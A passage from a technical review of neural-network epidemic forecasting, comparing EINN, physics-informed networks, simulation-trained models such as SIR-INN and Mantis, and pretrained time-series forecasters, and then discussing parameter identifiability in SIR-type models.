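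Those limits also came from researchers writing in 2024 about a wave that had ended in 2020. Nguyen and colleagues gave the plain SIR model constant rates. Giving it the same change in rates on the same day would test whether the network adds anything after the first month.

### EINN: passing the equations to a second network

A PINN whose only input is time cannot use data on travel, symptoms or hospital visits. A recurrent network can take such data as input, but time is then no longer the input, so automatic differentiation cannot directly compute the time derivatives in the equations. Rodríguez and colleagues designed EINN (AAAI 2023) to avoid this problem.

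EINN trains two networks that output the same compartments. Each first computes an internal summary, a list of numbers from which its last layers calculate the compartments:

```
time network:   t            →  summary e   →  compartments
data network:   data series  →  summary e′  →  compartments

slope of the data network's output  ≈  (change in output per change in e′) × (de/dt)
```

The data network supplies the first factor and the time network the second. The formula is valid only if the two summaries are nearly equal, so a separate penalty pulls them together. Rodríguez and colleagues first train without the equation penalty on the data network. Once the summaries match, they freeze the earlier layers and train the last ones with that penalty, then use only the data network to forecast.

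The time network's task is harder for COVID-19 because it must infer four compartments from deaths alone. To help, Rodríguez and colleagues add two more penalties. One applies if the number of susceptible people rises or the number of recovered people falls, and the other discourages sudden changes in the rates from one date to the next.

They forecast COVID-19 deaths up to eight weeks ahead for 47 US states and the country as a whole, from September 2020 to March 2021. The data network took 13 data series as input, including mobility, hospital data and Facebook surveys. In the table, error is a normalized RMSE, and correlation measures how well the forecasts followed the rise and fall of the epidemic.

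| Model | Error, weeks 1–4 | Error, weeks 5–8 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmental model | 2.35 | 7.14 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent network | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Recurrent network with a simple equation penalty | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| Time network alone (PINN) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| EINN without slope matching | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| EINN | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The simple penalty hardly changed the recurrent network's results. In that version, the network predicted the compartments and the rates together, and the loss penalized any mismatch between them. EINN halved the recurrent network's short-term error. Matching the slopes accounted for part of this gain and for nearly all of the improvement in correlation. (On influenza, it left the short-term error unchanged at 0.53.)

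It is somewhat uncertain how much the results depend on chance in training. Each model needed more than 700 separate trainings, and Rodríguez and colleagues say that repeating them all would take a great deal of computation. EINN's equation penalties apply only to dates with observations, so in the forecast weeks the data network follows the epidemic model only as far as it has learned to. This may help explain why EINN's forecasts followed the trend slightly less well than the compartmental model's.

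### A test on California's COVID-19 data

Rama and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested PINNs alone, against other networks or against simplified baselines. Qian and colleagues made a broader comparison, forecasting weekly COVID-19 cases, deaths and hospital admissions in California one to four weeks ahead, using data from July 2020 to April 2022.

The compartmental model has nine equations. It follows people from infection through diagnosis, hospital and death, with separate stages for cases and deaths that have occurred but are not yet reported. Two neural networks take time as their only input. One outputs all nine compartments, and the other outputs the transmission rate β(t), mobility and cumulative vaccine doses. Training fits the second network to the mobility and vaccine data, which also influence β(t) indirectly because the three outputs share the same internal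 layers.

The equation loss has a weight of 0.1. It includes a penalty for missing the nine starting values, which come from an earlier study by O'Dea and Drake, as do seven fixed parameters. Qian and colleagues first trained the PINN on weeks 1 to 17 and forecast weeks 18 to 21. They then added one week of data and trained it again, and continued until the training data reached week 89. (Rama and colleagues avoid weekly retraining by training their PINN once, in advance, for a range of parameter values.)

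The comparison includes a network with the same design as the PINN's first network but without the equations. It also includes a transformer and three recurrent networks: a basic recurrent neural network (RNN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. These four take the previous seven weeks of cases, deaths and admissions as input. The last method, GISST, is O'Dea and Drake's own. It uses the same compartmental model as the PINN but no neural network, and it represents changing rates with smooth curves called splines.

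The table gives the MASE of the four-week forecasts, calculated here as each model's error divided by that of a persistence forecast at the same horizon.

| Model | Cases | Deaths | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINN | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Same kind of network, no equations | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.97 |
| RNN | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| LSTM | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| GRU | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Transformer | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
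| GISST | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The PINN beat persistence for all three targets and had the lowest error for admissions. For cases, its error was slightly lower than the GRU's (0.85 against 0.90). GISST, a compartmental model, did better than the PINN for cases and had less than half its error for deaths, so a forecaster who already had GISST would have gained from the neural network only for admissions at this horizon. At one week, the PINN also had a lower error than GISST for cases (0.75 against 0.85).

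Qian and colleagues also report lower errors for their PINN than for EINN on COVID-19 deaths, such as 0.53 against 0.54 on one measure and 0.15 against 0.24 on another. These errors aren't directly comparable, because EINN's are averages over 48 regions from September 2020 to March 2021, while the PINN's come from California over a longer period.

The PINN's forecasts were accurate, but its estimated transmission rate did not follow the reference values, probably because six of the nine compartments had no data. Unobserved compartments can also make forecasts worse. *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics* reports that a measles PINN made better forecasts once another model had helped to reconstruct the number of susceptible people.

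### Did the equations prevent overfitting?

*Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* describes the equations in a PINN as an effective regularizer when data are scarce or noisy. Qian and colleagues argue the same, mainly on the evidence that adding the equations reduced their four-week error for cases from 1.65 to 0.85.

The network without equations is a weak comparator, though. Its only input is the date, so to forecast week 93 it has to extend a curve beyond the dates in its training data. This would be difficult even if the counts contained no noise to overfit. Its disadvantage for cases also grew with the horizon, from 0.91 against 0.75 at one week to 1.65 against 0.85 at four, and poor extrapolation would produce this pattern with or without overfitting.

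The recurrent networks offer a fairer comparison because their inputs show whether cases have recently been rising or falling. The PINN's advantage over them for cases shrinks to between 6% and 10% at four weeks. Qian and colleagues interpret the larger fluctuations in the recurrent networks' forecasts as overfitting. Some of those fluctuations may come from fitting noise, but a forecast that starts from the latest counts will also move whenever those counts do. The paper also describes using weight decay to train the PINN but mentions none for the recurrent networks.

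The weight-decay experiment described earlier suggests that the equations did not control overfitting by themselves. The table compares the average loss of accuracy over the four horizons when Qian and colleagues removed weight decay with the average increase in MASE when they removed the equations.

| What they removed | Cases | Deaths | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 22% | 9% | 43% |
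| Epidemic equations | 68% | 87% | 25% |

For admissions, weight decay mattered more than the equations. The second row probably overstates how much the equations protect against overfitting, since it also includes their help with extrapolation.

Very short records remained a problem too, since the PINN needed about 12 weeks of data to reach its usual accuracy. This suggests that the equations did not make up for most of the data missing from an eight-week record. Extending the record beyond 16 weeks brought little improvement, perhaps because variants and behaviour had changed since earlier in the pandemic.

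The PINN compares less well on probabilistic forecasts. The paper states that PINNs "consistently outperform" the other networks on both MASE and WIS, but its own results for cases contradict this at the longer horizons. The table gives each model's WIS divided by that of the persistence baseline.

| Weeks ahead | PINN | RNN | LSTM | GRU | GISST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
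| 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

At three weeks, the RNN and GRU beat the PINN, and the LSTM tied with it. At four weeks, all three clearly beat the PINN. But for deaths and admissions, the PINN beat all three at every horizon.

The PINN's four-week case forecasts had a lower average error than the RNN's but a worse WIS, possibly because of how Qian and colleagues built the intervals. They assumed a normal distribution around each forecast and used the same standard deviation every week, calculated from all 70 forecast errors at that horizon. A few very large misses would therefore have widened the PINN's intervals in every week, including quiet ones.

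A forecaster at the time could not have built these intervals, because the interval for week 21 used the model's errors up to week 90, more than a year later. The method also ensures that the intervals have roughly the right width on average, so they cannot show whether the PINN would have estimated its uncertainty accurately in real time.

Qian and colleagues chose the PINN's settings by hand as well. They varied the learning rate, network size, training length, weight decay and loss weights, and kept the combination with the best overall MASE and WIS. They describe no separate validation period, so the reported scores may partly reflect settings that happened to suit these weeks. For the recurrent networks and the transformer, they compared input windows of 3 to 15 weeks but report no search over other settings. The PINN's lead of 0.05 in MASE over the GRU, measured on one state and two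 large waves, could easily come from this difference in tuning.

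## Training a network on simulated epidemics

In the test by Qian and colleagues, adding the epidemic equations to the loss did not make up for a very short record. A compartmental model can also help in another way, by producing the missing data. The developer simulates many outbreaks and trains the network on them:

```
repeat many times:
    draw β, γ and the other parameters from chosen ranges
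    run the compartmental model to get the true course of an outbreak
    turn it into reported counts: leave out some cases, add delays and noise
    cut the counts into input windows and the weeks that follow them
    train the network to predict the following weeks
today: give the network the latest real counts
```

The developer can also train the network on real counts, either by mixing them with the simulations and giving each kind of data its own weight in the loss, or by training on simulations first and real counts afterwards. A second round of training on a short local record brings back some of the risk of overfitting.

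A network trained only on simulations is much less likely to overfit one noisy series. Each simulated outbreak has different noise, so memorizing the noise in one doesn't help predict the next. But the network can still learn quirks of the simulator, such as a fixed reporting delay.

### The range of simulations as a prior

With squared-error loss and enough training, a large enough network's forecast from any recent counts approaches the average of what came next in the simulated outbreaks that could have produced those counts. The choice of simulations, including how often each kind of outbreak appears, therefore determines the mechanistic prior.

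Suppose the simulated outbreaks have weekly growth rates, in log units, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and reported counts carry 20% noise. If the latest weekly count is 65% higher than the previous one, the measured growth rate is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.28. The best estimate given the simulations is 0.26, or growth of about 30% a week, because noise explains much of the jump. If eight weekly counts rise steadily by 65% a week, the best estimate is 64%.

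Hard limits on the range cause a different problem. If every simulated growth rate lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the real outbreak grows at 0.8, the average of the simulations cannot exceed 0.5, however many counts are available. The four-week forecast is then too low by a factor of at least 3.3. A real network could do even worse, because it was never trained on counts that rise so fast.

### SIR-INN: learning the solutions of one model

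*Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* introduced SIR-INN, which uses a narrow prior, the SIR model with constant rates. Rather than predicting future counts from past ones, its network takes a time t and the rates β and γ and returns S, I and R at that time. A solver would otherwise calculate these values.

```
once:       solve the SIR equations for 1,068 pairs of β and γ
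            train network(t, β, γ) → S, I, R to match the solutions
each week:  take the last five weekly counts
            use MCMC to find values of β, γ and τ that fit them
            keep 1,000 sets of values
            use the network to extend each set's curve into the future
            report the median and intervals of the 1,000 curves
```

The network has only about 1,200 weights. Each training epidemic starts with one infectious person in a million and lasts 600 days. The infectious period ranges from 2.5 to 12 days, and R0 from 0.75 to 2.5. Training also uses the informed loss described earlier. Changing the coefficient on this loss from 0.01 to 100 made little difference, probably because the solver's curves already satisfy the equations, so the two parts of the loss are consistent.

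Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk through possible parameter values. It tends to move towards values that make the data more probable, and in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its plausibility. SIR-INN's third parameter, τ, sets where the five observed weeks fall on the epidemic curve. The expected count for a week is the number of people who leave the susceptible compartment during that week. SIR-INN runs the walk for 10,000 steps and keeps the last 1,000.

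SIR-INN estimates all three parameters from scratch every week. This lets a model with constant rates follow a changing epidemic, but the estimated number of susceptible people can jump from one week to the next, because each fit does not account for how many people earlier infections removed from the susceptible group.

For Italian influenza, the estimates were stable, with β near 0.30, γ near 0.27 and R0 about 1.13. These values are well inside the training range, where the network closely matched the solver. For R0 far above that range, the network's mean squared error rose to as much as about 0.01, a typical error of 10% of the population. Even the SIR example with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, where R0 is 3, would require retraining.

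The developers tested SIR-INN on national data for influenza-like illness, measured in weekly cases per 1,000 patients. The table compares its forecasts for the next four weeks with those of the baseline used by Influcast, Italy's influenza forecasting hub.

| Season | Forecaster | MAE | WIS | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Baseline | 2.68 | 1.90 | 49% | 66% |
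| 2023–24 | SIR-INN | 2.28 | 1.63 | 11% | 39% |
| 2024–25 | Baseline | 2.54 | 1.71 | 14% | 52% |
| 2024–25 | SIR-INN | 1.98 | 1.36 | 24% | 58% |

SIR-INN's WIS was 14% lower than the baseline's in the first season and 20% lower in the second. In 2023–24, its forecasts were too low early in the season, and after the peak they showed the epidemic dying out too quickly. The 2024–25 season had a small early peak followed by a larger one, and the forecast made in week 50 did not predict the later rise.

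The intervals were much too narrow. One likely reason is that the model assumes Poisson noise. At 15 cases per 1,000, it predicts 15,000 cases in its population of one million, with a standard deviation of only 0.8%. Real counts are far noisier, so MCMC rejects parameter values that it should keep. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the assumed noise is even smaller with a population of ten million, yet coverage of the 90% intervals rose to 66% in the first season and 63% in the second. The intervals also leave out any future change in transmission, since β stays constant along each curve.

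The developers also compared SIR-INN with the eight individual models that teams submitted to Influcast in 2023–24. SIR-INN ranked fifth of the nine, with a WIS of 0.98 relative to the baseline. Two mechanistic models scored 0.54 and 0.58, and the ensemble scored 0.57. The comparison is rough because the other models' scores include regional forecasts and SIR-INN's are national only, but SIR-INN was still well behind the best epidemic models.

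The developers show their ten-week forecasts around the 2023–24 peak only as plots. In the forecast from week 50, all ten later observations fell inside the 90% interval, but the predicted peak came too late in every forecast, by up to four weeks.

### What does the network add to a solver?

A solver can compute the same SIR curves exactly. The preprint of *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* compares a solver with the network on the 2024–25 season, using the same MCMC settings. The solver had a higher MAE (2.00 vs. 1.98) and WIS (1.49 vs. 1.36), but its 90% coverage was slightly better (64% vs. 58%). The calculations took 444 seconds in total with the solver and 249 with the network.

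A saving of about three minutes matters little to an agency that forecasts once a week. The lower WIS isn't good evidence for the network either. Since its task is to copy the solver, it can only beat the solver through errors in the copy or luck in the random sampling. Small changes to the set-up also moved the score by more than the gap between network and solver:

| Version | WIS, 2023–24 | WIS, 2024–25 |
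|---|---|---|
| SIR-INN | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| Trained on noisy simulations | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| Bell-shaped instead of flat priors for β and γ | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Population of ten million | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| Solver instead of network | not reported | 1.49 |

None of the changes helped in both seasons. Every version still beat the baseline, so SIR-INN's advantage probably comes from the SIR model and the weekly refitting. A network that imitates the simulation would be more useful for a large simulation such as GLEAM, because each run is slow and MCMC needs thousands. An age-structured successor to SIR-INN provides a fuller test.

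### Adding simulated data to one local outbreak

Data augmentation uses an even narrower range of simulations. The developer fits a compartmental model to the local outbreak and trains the network on the fitted curve, which has more points than the original data.

In *A data augmentation strategy for deep neural networks*, Awais, Ali and colleagues (2025) did this for the first COVID-19 wave in Italy and Spain. They estimated β and γ from the two to three weeks before lockdown. For the period after lockdown, they multiplied β by a contact factor between 0 and 1 and chose its value for each day so that the model reproduced the reported number of infected people. They then solved the model in steps of 0.2 days, which turned about 115 daily values for Italy into roughly 570.

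Awais and colleagues trained each network on either the real or the simulated series and tested it on the first half of July 2020. Training on simulated data did not clearly improve the forecasts of a network whose only input was time. For an autoregressive network, which predicts the next value from the previous two, the improvement was clear, especially in Italy. They show these results only in plots.

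The extra points contain little new information. A contact factor that can change every day lets the model fit noise in the counts as well as the epidemic, and Awais and colleagues note that jumps in the factor suggest measurement errors. The simulated series is therefore close to a smooth line through the real data, with no second outbreak from which the network could learn how other epidemics develop.

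A follow-up study, *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting*, used somewhat more varied simulations. Its model of Lombardy's second COVID-19 wave includes people without symptoms, and one version also has age groups. Recovery times are uncertain, so the researchers ran the model with five values of an uncertainty parameter and fitted the other parameters separately for each. The training period, from 21 October 2020 to 8 January 2021, has 80 daily counts. The five runs, in steps of 0.2 days, supply about 2,000 simulated values for the same period.

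The table gives the largest error over the next ten days, in units of 0.0001 on the study's normalized scale.

| Group | Autoregressive, real data | Autoregressive, simulated | PINN, real data | PINN, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 12 | 2.1 | 12 | 10 |
| Ages 25–49 | 16 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Over 75 | 15 | 17 | 27 | 14 |

Simulated data cut the autoregressive network's error by more than 80% for the whole population, and by about 90% in every age group under 75. Among people over 75, the network's error rose slightly. The PINN improved in all groups, but by only 17% for the whole population.

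These gains may partly reflect information from the test period. The researchers estimated the contact factor for each date from a one-week window that extends four days past it, so the last simulated training values depend on counts from the first few days of the test, which lasted only ten days.

In a longer test, the networks trained on data up to 19 November and forecast to 3 January. The PINN reproduced the peak, but the autoregressive network did not. Both trained only on simulated data, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of augmentation.

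Two simple controls would help explain the results of both studies. One is a forecast from the fitted compartmental model, with the contact factor held at its last value. The other is a network trained on a smooth curve through the real counts, without an epidemic model. If that network did as well as the networks trained on simulated epidemics, the benefit would come from smoothing and more closely spaced data points.

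### Mantis: learning from many kinds of outbreak

A developer can also train the network on a very wide range of simulations. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* examines whether a single pretrained model could capture what outbreaks of different pathogens have in common, and then adapt to a new pathogen with little data. A foundation model is a model trained once on a broad collection of data for use on many tasks.

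In *Simulation as Supervision*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) pretrain a network on varied simulations and call it a simulation-grounded neural network. They argue that a PINN can be brittle when its equations are wrong, and put the epidemiological knowledge into the training data instead. In a dengue test, their approach beat physics-constrained models even when both were built on the false assumption that dengue spreads directly from person to person.

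The same group then built a general disease forecaster, described in *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025). They trained it only on simulated outbreaks, which cover more than 400 million days, or over a million years. Some simulated diseases spread from person to person, others through insects or the environment. For person-to-person diseases, the simulator randomly includes or omits a latent stage, infections without symptoms and waning immunity. The transmission rate jumps to new values at random dates, and the simulator adds seasonal variation and superspreading. A reporting model then hides some cases, delays others and adds noise.

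Mantis takes up to 112 weeks of counts and predicts quantiles of future cases, hospital admissions or deaths. It can also use a related series, such as admissions when forecasting deaths. Unlike SIR-INN, it has no separate step for estimating parameters. The network learns during training to forecast directly from recent counts, so it doesn't need to be fitted to a new outbreak.

Dudley and colleagues tested Mantis on state-level COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, using, as far as possible, the data available at each forecast date. They compared it with forecasts that teams submitted to the CDC at the time and with models they refitted every week. The table gives the errors relative to a persistence baseline.

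| Forecaster | MAE | WIS | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| CDC ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| DeepGLEAM | 0.78 | 0.83 | 91% |
| SARIMA | 1.08 | 1.10 | 81% |
| LSTM | 1.37 | 1.54 | 70% |

Mantis matched the ensemble and easily beat the LSTM, which was trained only on real data. But UMass-MechBayes, a compartmental model fitted to each state's data by Bayesian methods, was practically as good. On this evidence, the main advantage of Mantis over a good epidemic model is convenience, since a health department without modellers could use it on a single series of counts.

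The comparison also favors Mantis because its developers designed the simulator after the pandemic and made sure that its range included COVID-like outbreaks. The teams that submitted forecasts in 2020 had to guess what such an outbreak might look like. A fair test of the prior requires a disease that emerges after the developers have finalized the simulations.

Across influenza, dengue, smallpox, scarlet fever and hepatitis B, Mantis had 15% to 25% less error than persistence. The competing models, an LSTM and two statistical methods, were weaker. Mantis's 95% intervals were only slightly too narrow, containing 87% to 92% of observations. An expanded version of *Mantis* covers 78 competing models and 16 diseases.

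To measure the value of the simulations, Dudley and colleagues trained the same network on real COVID-19 data alone, starting with the first few months and adding more as the pandemic went on. Its error was 262% higher. This probably overstates the benefit, because such a large network is a poor choice for so little data. The LSTM, a more reasonable choice, had about twice the error of Mantis. The larger size did help once there were enough simulations. An LSTM with about 1/200 as many weights as Mantis had 89% more error after training on the same simulated data.

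Two cases test Mantis outside its usual range. None of the simulated diseases had an average infectious period longer than ten days, whereas hepatitis B can persist for years. Mantis still had the best WIS for hepatitis B, but Dudley and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test because the counts mostly fluctuate around a steady level. For dengue in the Brazilian state of Alagoas, Mantis accurately predicted the height of the 2004 surge but placed it 18 weeks too early. The researchers attribute this error to the lack of related data series. A forecaster with several years of local records might have learned the usual dengue season.

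*Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated outbreaks used to train Mantis, reports that public health agencies in several countries now use the model to follow outbreaks. Simulations also record quantities that surveillance never measures directly, such as the true number of infections and R_t, so developers can train networks to estimate these as well as future counts.

### Forecasters pretrained on real time series

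Other foundation models, such as Chronos and TimesFM, learn from real time series in many fields, including electricity use and road traffic. They contain no epidemic equations, but they can learn how trends, seasons and noise usually behave and apply this to a new series without training on it.

| Forecaster | Source of its prior | Local data it needs | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
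| SIR-INN | One SIR model | About five weekly counts | Transmission changes within the forecast period |
| Augmentation | A model fitted to the local outbreak | Enough counts to fit that model | The fitted model extrapolates badly |
| Mantis | Many simulated diseases | A short recent series | An outbreak outside the simulated range |
| Chronos, TimesFM | Real series from many fields | A recent series, with past seasons if timing matters | A turning point that the recent counts don't signal |

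Nothing in particular leads a general forecasting model to connect a slowing epidemic with a shrinking number of susceptible people. This matters less for forecasts a few weeks ahead, where recent growth is a good guide. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five general models on diseases including influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue, and found that their short-term forecasts were highly accurate.

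*EpiCastBench* (2026) compares newer models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, with 13 other methods. In one set of results for eight countries and regions, Chronos-2 had the lowest error in six, including a tie with TimesFM in Czechia. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest error in Colombia, and a KAN, the type of network used in KAN-ODEs, had the lowest for the European Union. KAN also did best on most measures for chickenpox.

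The same results show how much pretraining can help when the local record is short or awkward. N-BEATS, one of the better networks on 18 years of Japanese tuberculosis data, had a larger error than the naive forecast in five of the eight places. The pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM beat the naive forecast in all eight.

Dudley and colleagues viewed general models less favourably. They found that neither the original Chronos nor TimePFN, another general model, was competitive with Mantis or their other comparators. They left both out of their results, so the size of the gap is unknown. The newer version of Chronos may be better, and the first wave of a new disease is also harder to forecast for a model that relies on familiar patterns. *EpiCastBench* includes neither Mantis nor a compartmental model in its comparison, so its results can't show whether simulated epidemics are better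 training data than real series from other fields.

Real data from other diseases are an alternative to simulated epidemics. *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications* (2026) trains forecasting models on records of 66 infectious diseases from several surveillance systems. Such records include real reporting delays and revisions, which a simulator can only imitate. But they cover only past outbreaks, whereas a simulator can also produce combinations of transmissibility, immunity and season that nobody has observed.

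## Unobserved compartments and parameters the data cannot separate

A simulator records every compartment, but surveillance of a real epidemic usually covers only reported cases, hospital admissions or deaths. A forecaster therefore has to infer the number of susceptible people, and often several rates, from one noisy series. Several sets of values may fit that series equally well but lead to different forecasts, even when the equations are correct.

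A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data would single out one set of parameter values, and practically identifiable if the noisy data at hand narrow those values down enough to be useful. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) advises checking structural identifiability first, because more data of the same kind cannot fix a structural problem.

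### Two epidemics with the same early growth

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections in an SIR model grow at the rate β − γ:

```
I(t) ≈ I(0) · exp((β − γ) t)
```

The early curve depends only on the difference between β and γ, but R0 is their ratio. The peak share of the population infectious at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

| β per day | γ per day | Growth per day | R0 | Infectious at the peak | Infected by the end |
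|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6% | 58% |

Both epidemics double every 2.8 days at first. Even with a direct count of infectious people, the two curves would differ by only about 5% when 1% of the population is infectious. At that point, the epidemic with an R0 of 2 is less than three weeks from its peak. Reporting noise of 10% or 20% easily hides a 5% difference.

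Waiting until an epidemic nears its peak can still leave R0 poorly determined. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated 1,000 noisy versions of an epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 per day, roughly like COVID-19 in New York City before the lockdown of March 2020. They fitted an SIR model to each version, using daily counts up to about the peak, when more than half the population had caught the disease. The estimates of β and γ rose and fell together, so their difference was well determined, but the estimates of their ratio, R0, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01 when the true value was 3.

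Their formula for telling two parameter pairs apart implies that a standard statistical test would fail half the time to distinguish an infectious period of 14 days from one of 40, given 60 days of counts with 20% noise and every infection detected.

Fitting real data can produce implausible estimates. Melikechi and colleagues fitted the first two weeks of New York City's reported cases, assuming that the city had detected 5% of infections. The best fit had β = 4.82 and γ = 4.22 per day, which implies an infectious period of less than six hours. The difference between the two, 0.6 per day, matched the growth rate of reported cases, which expanding testing had probably inflated.

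In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) found that when an SIR model is fitted to counts of infectious people, R0 and the final size of the outbreak are often poorly identified, while the early growth rate and the height and timing of the peak are identified better. This is encouraging for forecasters once growth has begun to slow. Before then, the same growth is compatible with peaks of 6% and 15%, as in the table.

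### How many people are still susceptible?

Estimating the number of susceptible people from reported cases requires knowing what share of infections is reported. In a city of a million people with an R0 of 2 and no prior immunity, infections peak when half the population has caught the disease. Reported cases grow at the same early rate whether the city detects 40% of infections or 10%, but the peak comes after 200,000 reported cases at 40% detection and after only 50,000 at 10%.

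Trejo and Hengartner (2022), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, show that the reporting fraction can be estimated only after the susceptible population has started to shrink. Ignoring under-reporting barely affects the estimate of the transmission rate β before that point, but the error grows afterwards. If 40% of infections are reported and 80% of the population is still susceptible, an SIR model that treats reported cases as all cases underestimates β by about 13%. The model fits the slowdown with a transmission rate that is too low because it leaves out most of the people who have become immune. Trejo and Hengartner warn that health officials could then declare an epidemic under control too early.

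Prior immunity adds an ambiguity that even a complete epidemic curve cannot resolve. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, prove this for an SIR model in which a share π of the population starts out immune and a constant fraction p of infections is reported. The rate at which each infectious person infects others is:

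```
β S/N  =  β (1 − π)  −  (β/p) × (reported cases so far / N)
```

If γ is known, the reported curve determines β(1 − π) and β/p. These two combinations contain three unknowns, β, π and p, so many sets of values produce exactly the same curve. The table shows two such sets, with time measured in infectious periods so that γ = 1.

| | Some prior immunity | No prior immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Immune at the start | 30% | 0% |
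| R0 | 1.9 | 1.33 |
| Infections reported | 40% | 28% |
| Reported cases, as a share of the population | 13% | 13% |
| Infected during the wave | 32% | 45% |
| Still susceptible afterwards | 38% | 55% |

(For the case without prior immunity, Bergström and colleagues print an R0 of 1.14 and a reporting fraction of 24%. Those values keep β/p the same but not β(1 − π), and they would more than halve the early growth rate.)

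Both sets give the same forecast of reported cases as long as these values stay constant. The forecasts differ when something acts directly on the susceptible population, such as vaccination. Vaccinating 10% of the population, all of them susceptible, would lower R_t by 0.19 in the population with prior immunity and by 0.13 in the other.

A latent stage adds another ambiguity. According to *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (2026), the curve of infectious people determines the sum and the product of the latent rate σ and the recovery rate γ, but not which rate is which. For example, with the COVID-19 values from Rama and colleagues (a latent period of 3.7 days and an infectious period of 2.5 days), a fully susceptible population has the same infectious curve as one that is 68% susceptible and has the two periods swapped. The swap raises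 R0 by 48%. A forecaster can rule it out only by knowing one of the periods or the initial number of susceptible people.

### What a flexible network adds to the problem

A network that supplies β(t) makes the recovery rate γ harder to identify, because almost any γ can fit the same infection curve with a suitable β(t). If infections are growing by 5% a day, R_t is 1.5 for γ = 0.1, 1.2 for γ = 0.25 and 1.1 for γ = 0.5, and comparing training losses cannot determine which is right.

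Loman and colleagues prove a similar result for learned functions in general. Suppose a network learns part of dI/dt as a function of I, alongside the known term −γI. Raising γ by 0.1 and adding 0.1·I to the network's output leaves the equation unchanged. The data therefore cannot test the known term, and this hybrid model is equivalent to a neural ODE without any epidemic equations. If the data cover enough of the compartments, using the learned function in more than one equation can remove the ambiguity. For example, the function could represent new infections, which are subtracted from S and added to I.

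A neural ODE is structurally identifiable only if the data cover every compartment. Full observation still isn't enough in practice. The neural ODEs of Su and colleagues fitted the first fifth of an SIR epidemic but failed to forecast the rest. A likely reason is that the training data contained no examples of how the epidemic behaves later, when far fewer people are susceptible.

Su and colleagues then trained a model both forwards and backwards in time. One network compresses the observations up to a chosen date into a hidden state, a neural ODE moves that state five steps in each direction, and a second network converts the results into compartment sizes. The loss penalizes errors in both directions. The forecasts were still poor, whether the network was given all three compartments or only infections. Running the model backwards checks it against data from the same training period, so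 it adds no information about the unobserved compartments or the future.

An informed loss worked better, but the improvement was limited. Su and colleagues trained a network to output the compartments, jointly learned constant rates, and placed collocation points across the whole period, including the forecast period. The table summarizes their results, which they show only as plots.

| Simulated epidemic | All compartments observed | Only infections observed |
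|---|---|---|
| SIR | Accurate forecast | Accurate forecast |
| SIRS | Accurate forecast | Wrong unobserved compartments and poor long-range forecast |

Waning immunity gives the model another way to fit a rise in infections. Suppose that 40% of a population is susceptible and R0 is 2, so R_t is 0.8 and infections are falling. Some months later, R_t has risen to 1.2. Immunity may have waned until 60% are susceptible, or β may have risen by half. The next wave peaks after another 10% of the population has been infected if immunity has waned, but after about 7% if β has risen.

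Su and colleagues conclude that the informed loss was too weak to recover the system from infections alone. However, their simpler hybrid, described earlier, solves the SIRS equations at every step and forecast simulated SIRS epidemics accurately from infections alone. The soft constraint may therefore explain part of the failure, and the same data may have been enough for a stricter method.

### Reconstructing susceptible people for measles

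The unobserved number of susceptible people can be reconstructed unusually well for measles before vaccination. Nearly every child eventually caught the disease and became immune for life, so births added susceptible people and infections removed them. *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics* uses this in a hybrid forecaster for London, with two-weekly case counts from England and Wales between 1944 and 1965.

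The researchers first applied the time-series SIR model (TSIR), a classical method that advances the epidemic in two-week steps:

```
next susceptible  =  susceptible + births − infections
next infections   =  β × (infections)^α × susceptible     (on average)
```

The exponent α adjusts for imperfect mixing. TSIR reconstructs the susceptible population by comparing cumulative births with cumulative reported cases. Over many years the two rise together, and the ratio of cases to births gives the reporting fraction. Susceptible people accumulate when births exceed infections, and a large outbreak depletes them.

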